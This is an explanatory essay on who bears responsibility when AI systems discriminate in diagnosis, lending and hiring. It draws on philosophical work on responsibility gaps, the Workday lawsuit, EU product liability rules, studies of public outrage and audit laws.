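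Discrimination also differs from a single unexpected error because developers can detect it as a pattern. They can't foresee which woman's tumour a model will miss, but they can measure how often it misses tumours in women and in men. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistics about a machine's performance because they cannot guarantee that it will make no mistakes. That is true of individual cases, but people can control a discriminatory pattern without predicting any one of the errors in it. Similarly, a factory owner who releases a poison isn't excused by not knowing which neighbours will fall ill. Developers have a better excuse for not knowing about a pattern when the group is too small to test.

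### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several problems:

- A culpability gap arises when nobody had the intention, foresight or control that blame requires.
- A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their own decisions to one another. Their example is a doctor who uses diagnostic software whose reasoning neither she nor its designers can follow.
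- A public accountability gap arises when a public body can't explain itself to citizens, often because a private contractor wrote the software and keeps its workings secret.
- An active responsibility gap arises when people fail to recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. An example is a manager who sincerely believes that a product's side effects on the public are not her concern.

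Some of these gaps in responsibility are older than machine learning. Large organisations have long had what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a harm and no one seems to be to blame. AI adds more contributors, such as data suppliers and outside developers, and makes it harder for any of them to see what the others did.

The active responsibility gap matters most for discrimination because it arises before any harm. Lenders that keep demographic data from their modellers create this gap on purpose, because the modellers cannot take responsibility for a disparity they don't know about.

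### Accepting a risk and taking responsibility

One reply to Matthias is that society already accepts harms for which nobody is to blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution. They think people may use a risky technology if it reduces the total risk, it minimises the risk to each person, and its makers have reduced failures as far as is technically feasible. In their view, accidents that still happen under these conditions are nobody's fault, and this is not a moral problem.

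Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but nobody has for AI. The objection is weaker in lending and diagnosis, where a developer can at least count errors by group and look for a better model. A company that has done neither cannot claim to have taken every reasonable precaution.

Simpson and Müller's requirement about the risk to each person also means that a hospital cannot defend itself by saying it knowingly accepted a 5% chance of missed tumours because the software saves lives overall. If the rate is 3% for men and 10% for women, and the hospital never checked, it did not knowingly accept the risk to women. It also accepted that risk on patients' behalf without asking them.

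Another reply is that people can take responsibility for a harm without being to blame for it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that the people and institutions involved in medical AI share responsibility in this way. The idea resembles the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels, and we expect him to want to do something for the family.

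A hospital that took this attitude would tell the patient what happened, apologise, pay for her treatment and check other women's scans, even if it had tested the software properly. That would meet most of her needs. But the practice is voluntary, and it depends on the institutions least likely to adopt it. If the hospital refuses, she has to rely on what the law requires. If the hospital was also careless and pays, the question of whether it was to blame may never be examined.

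### A missed tumour

Suppose a woman has a visible tumour on her chest X-ray. The software does not flag it, the radiologist reports the image as normal, and another hospital finds the cancer a year later. A data company had sold the software's developer a collection of images in which 80% of the patients were men.

| | What they could know | What they could control | Whom they can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
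| Data company | That few of the images came from women | Which images it sold and how it described them | The developer, which chose to train on them |
| Developer | The missed-case rate for women, if it tested | The training, the tests and the warnings to buyers | The hospital, which agreed to check the software locally, and the radiologist |
| Hospital | The software's errors among its own patients, if it looked | The purchase, the threshold and the radiologists' workload | The developer's claims and the regulator's clearance |
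| Radiologist | What the image shows and the patient's history | The report | The software, and the hospital that set the pace of work |

The data company has the best excuse if it described its images honestly. The developer and the hospital could both have discovered the problem, but the developer could have done so before any patient was harmed, and could also have fixed the cause. The hospital could not retrain the model, but it could have warned its radiologists, lowered the threshold for women or bought another product. The radiologist had the most influence over this patient's diagnosis, though less than any of the others over the wider pattern.

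American malpractice law focuses on the radiologist. The patient must show that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused her injury. The software's failure to flag a tumour is no defence if a competent radiologist would have seen it. But the patient may lose if many competent radiologists would have missed it, even though a better model would have caught it.

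She can also sue the hospital. A hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and many states also hold it liable for its own, such as failing to maintain safe equipment. Many American radiologists work for independent practices, in which case the hospital may deny liability for their negligence. A claim against the developer is less certain because courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law. In each claim, she seeks compensation for her own injury. The software's tendency to miss more tumours in women matters mainly as evidence that the developer or the hospital should have acted.

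In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about this tendency to blame the nearest human. She compares the person blamed to a car's crumple zone, except that the person protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the driver. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. They received much of the criticism, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

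Elish's cases don't show how often this happens, and the last person in the chain is sometimes rightly to blame, as when a radiologist signs reports without looking at the images. Blame is unfair when the person had formal authority but lacked the time, information or training to use it. A hospital that doubles each radiologist's X-ray workload because it has bought software helps cause the mistakes that follow. It also can't assume that doctors will correct a biased model, since such models made clinicians much less accurate in the Jabbour study.

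### An unlawful refusal

Suppose a bank refuses a Black applicant in a state that still prohibits unjustified disparities. Its fair lending team had found an alternative model that was almost as accurate and would have approved more Black applicants, including this one. An executive rejected the alternative to avoid a small loss of profit, and a court later rules that the bank should have used it.

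Responsibility is clearer in lending than in the hospital. The people who built the model controlled its design but may not have known about the disparity. The fair lending team knew about it but could only give advice. The executive knew and could choose, which satisfies both of Matthias's conditions. There may also be a written record, since participants in the study by Black and colleagues described memos, prepared for regulators, that list a model's variables and test results, any workable alternatives, and the reasons for not adopting them.

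A bank that never looks for alternatives leaves no record of them. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that a company may add to its legal risk by testing when no law requires it, since a bank that finds a disparity and does nothing is in a worse position than one that can say it did not know. Excusing ignorance therefore gives banks a reason not to test, which is a strong reason to treat failure to run a cheap and obvious test as a fault in itself.

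A bank can still blame its suppliers for a discriminatory result. Black and colleagues note that US fair lending law covers institutions that provide credit directly but not, for instance, vendors of credit scores. The bank must therefore answer for disparities that a purchased score helps create, even though it may be unable to examine how the vendor calculated the score. The vendor, which can examine the calculation, has no duty under those laws to reduce the disparity. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling gave credit agencies duties of their own, but these concern explanation and review more than equal results.

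Contracts can also change who pays. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $100,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If a patient wins $2 million from the hospital for an error the developer caused, the hospital can recover only $100,000 from the developer. The contract doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it, but it leaves the developer with little financial reason to prevent the next error. A small bank or clinic may be unable to negotiate better terms.

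The duty to test small groups should also fall on whoever is best able to do it. If 20 hospitals each have 20 ill patients from a minority group, no single hospital can measure the missed-case rate for that group precisely. Together they have 400 such patients, which is enough for a useful estimate. The developer that supplies all 20 hospitals is often best placed to combine their results, so it should have to do this, and each hospital should have to report its errors to the developer.

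### The Workday case

A closely watched American test of vendor liability comes from hiring. In 2023, job applicants sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its AI tools discriminated against Black people, women, disabled people and people over 40 when they applied to companies that used the tools. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants.

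Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Lin mostly rejected Workday's attempt to dismiss later additions to the lawsuit on June 22, 2026. She allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. She also ruled that California law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

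In November, Workday asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions". It says each employer decides which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. The records the applicants' lawyers obtained contain no ages, so their expert could not analyse age. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

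Workday's filings also show how little an applicant can see. According to the company, applicants reported the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This may mean that the software made no difference, or equally that rejected applicants can't tell whether software was involved. Claims Journal reports that experts think this ignorance helps explain why there have been so few lawsuits.

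The analogy with lending is imperfect because different statutes govern the two fields. Regulation B treats anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions as a creditor. A company whose model approves loans without human review has a weaker claim to be only a supplier than one that sells a general score for each bank to use as it likes. If the applicants win against Workday, refused borrowers will have a persuasive example but not a binding precedent. They would still have to overcome the 2026 rule on unintended disparities.

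### What the new European liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A patient with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to the patient.

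The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and lost data. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable. A woman whose cancer spread because an X-ray model missed it could claim under the directive, but an applicant refused a loan would have to use discrimination law instead, normally against the lender.

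Even the patient would have to show that the software was defective, meaning it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. All diagnostic software misses some tumours, so one miss proves little. Evidence that this software misses twice as many in women as in men would help her, and the rules on disclosure may be the only way she can get it. If the hospital had only used the software, its liability would depend on other national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims over careless use of AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

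### Less outrage at algorithms

People with no legal claim can still pressure a company through complaints, boycotts and bad publicity. In eight studies, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that this pressure may be weaker when an algorithm discriminates (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*).

The studies concerned discrimination against women in hiring. In the first, 240 Americans read about either a human recruiter or an algorithm that rated CVs from one to five stars and treated women worse. The researchers based the story on a tool Amazon developed and then abandoned. Later studies included a broad British sample and employees of Norwegian technology firms. Participants were less outraged by the algorithm and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable, mainly because they thought an algorithm was less likely to be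 motivated by prejudice. They also gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

In an earlier draft, Bigman and colleagues reported that people were more likely to endorse racial stereotypes after reading about discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. The later version's eight studies do not include that experiment, so it deserves less weight. If the effect occurs in lending, a biased model could cause Black applicants to be refused loans and also lead other people to think the refusals were deserved.

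Participants were right that a model has no prejudice, and some of the difference in outrage may be reasonable because deliberate sexism is worse than an oversight. But a company that chose a model and skipped an obvious test has also treated women's interests carelessly, and the women lose the same jobs or loans. If the public is satisfied once it learns that a computer was involved, a company can discriminate with less backlash by automating its decisions.

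The studies measured how people react to short stories about strangers, so they don't show how a refused borrower or a patient whose cancer was missed would feel. Weak public outrage also doesn't always prevent accountability. New York's regulators demanded answers from UnitedHealth soon after researchers published the evidence about its cost-predicting software. Still, fairness in lending and medicine should not depend on remedies that work only when many people are angry.

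### Comparing the remedies

Bank supervision doesn't depend on complaints, whereas the US agency for employment discrimination relies on them almost entirely. Examiners can also require a bank to correct a weakness. American hospitals have no close equivalent of bank examinations for their models. But bank supervision is confidential, so the public can't easily judge how well it works. It also depends on who is in office. According to Black and colleagues, the CFPB used an internal memo to stop bias examinations based only on statistics before it changed the regulation.

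Published audits would give outsiders more information. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their tools fall under it. An audit law therefore needs a clear scope and someone to enforce it. The auditor also needs data on the groups concerned, as the missing ages in the Workday case show.

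Strict liability makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so people can be compensated even if no one has established who deserves blame. It can also encourage prevention. Suppose a model misses ten more tumours a year in women than a better version would, each missed tumour costs the patient $1 million, and training the better version would cost $4 million. If all ten patients recover their losses, the developer saves money within a year by fixing the model. If only two discover the error and win, the developer pays $2 million a year and may delay the repair. Strict liability works much better if the company must also search for the people it has harmed and tell them.

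Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating such legal changes as sufficient, because a company can pay compensation while nobody inside it feels responsible for preventing harm. One way for a bank or hospital to address this is to name one person to answer for how each important model treats different groups. British financial regulators already assign responsibilities to individual senior managers at banks, and can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

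If a bank names the head of its fair lending team as the person accountable, but that person can only recommend a better model, they could become another crumple zone, blamed for harm they had no power to prevent. The bank should name the executive who can reject the recommendation, and require that executive to sign the reasons for any rejection.
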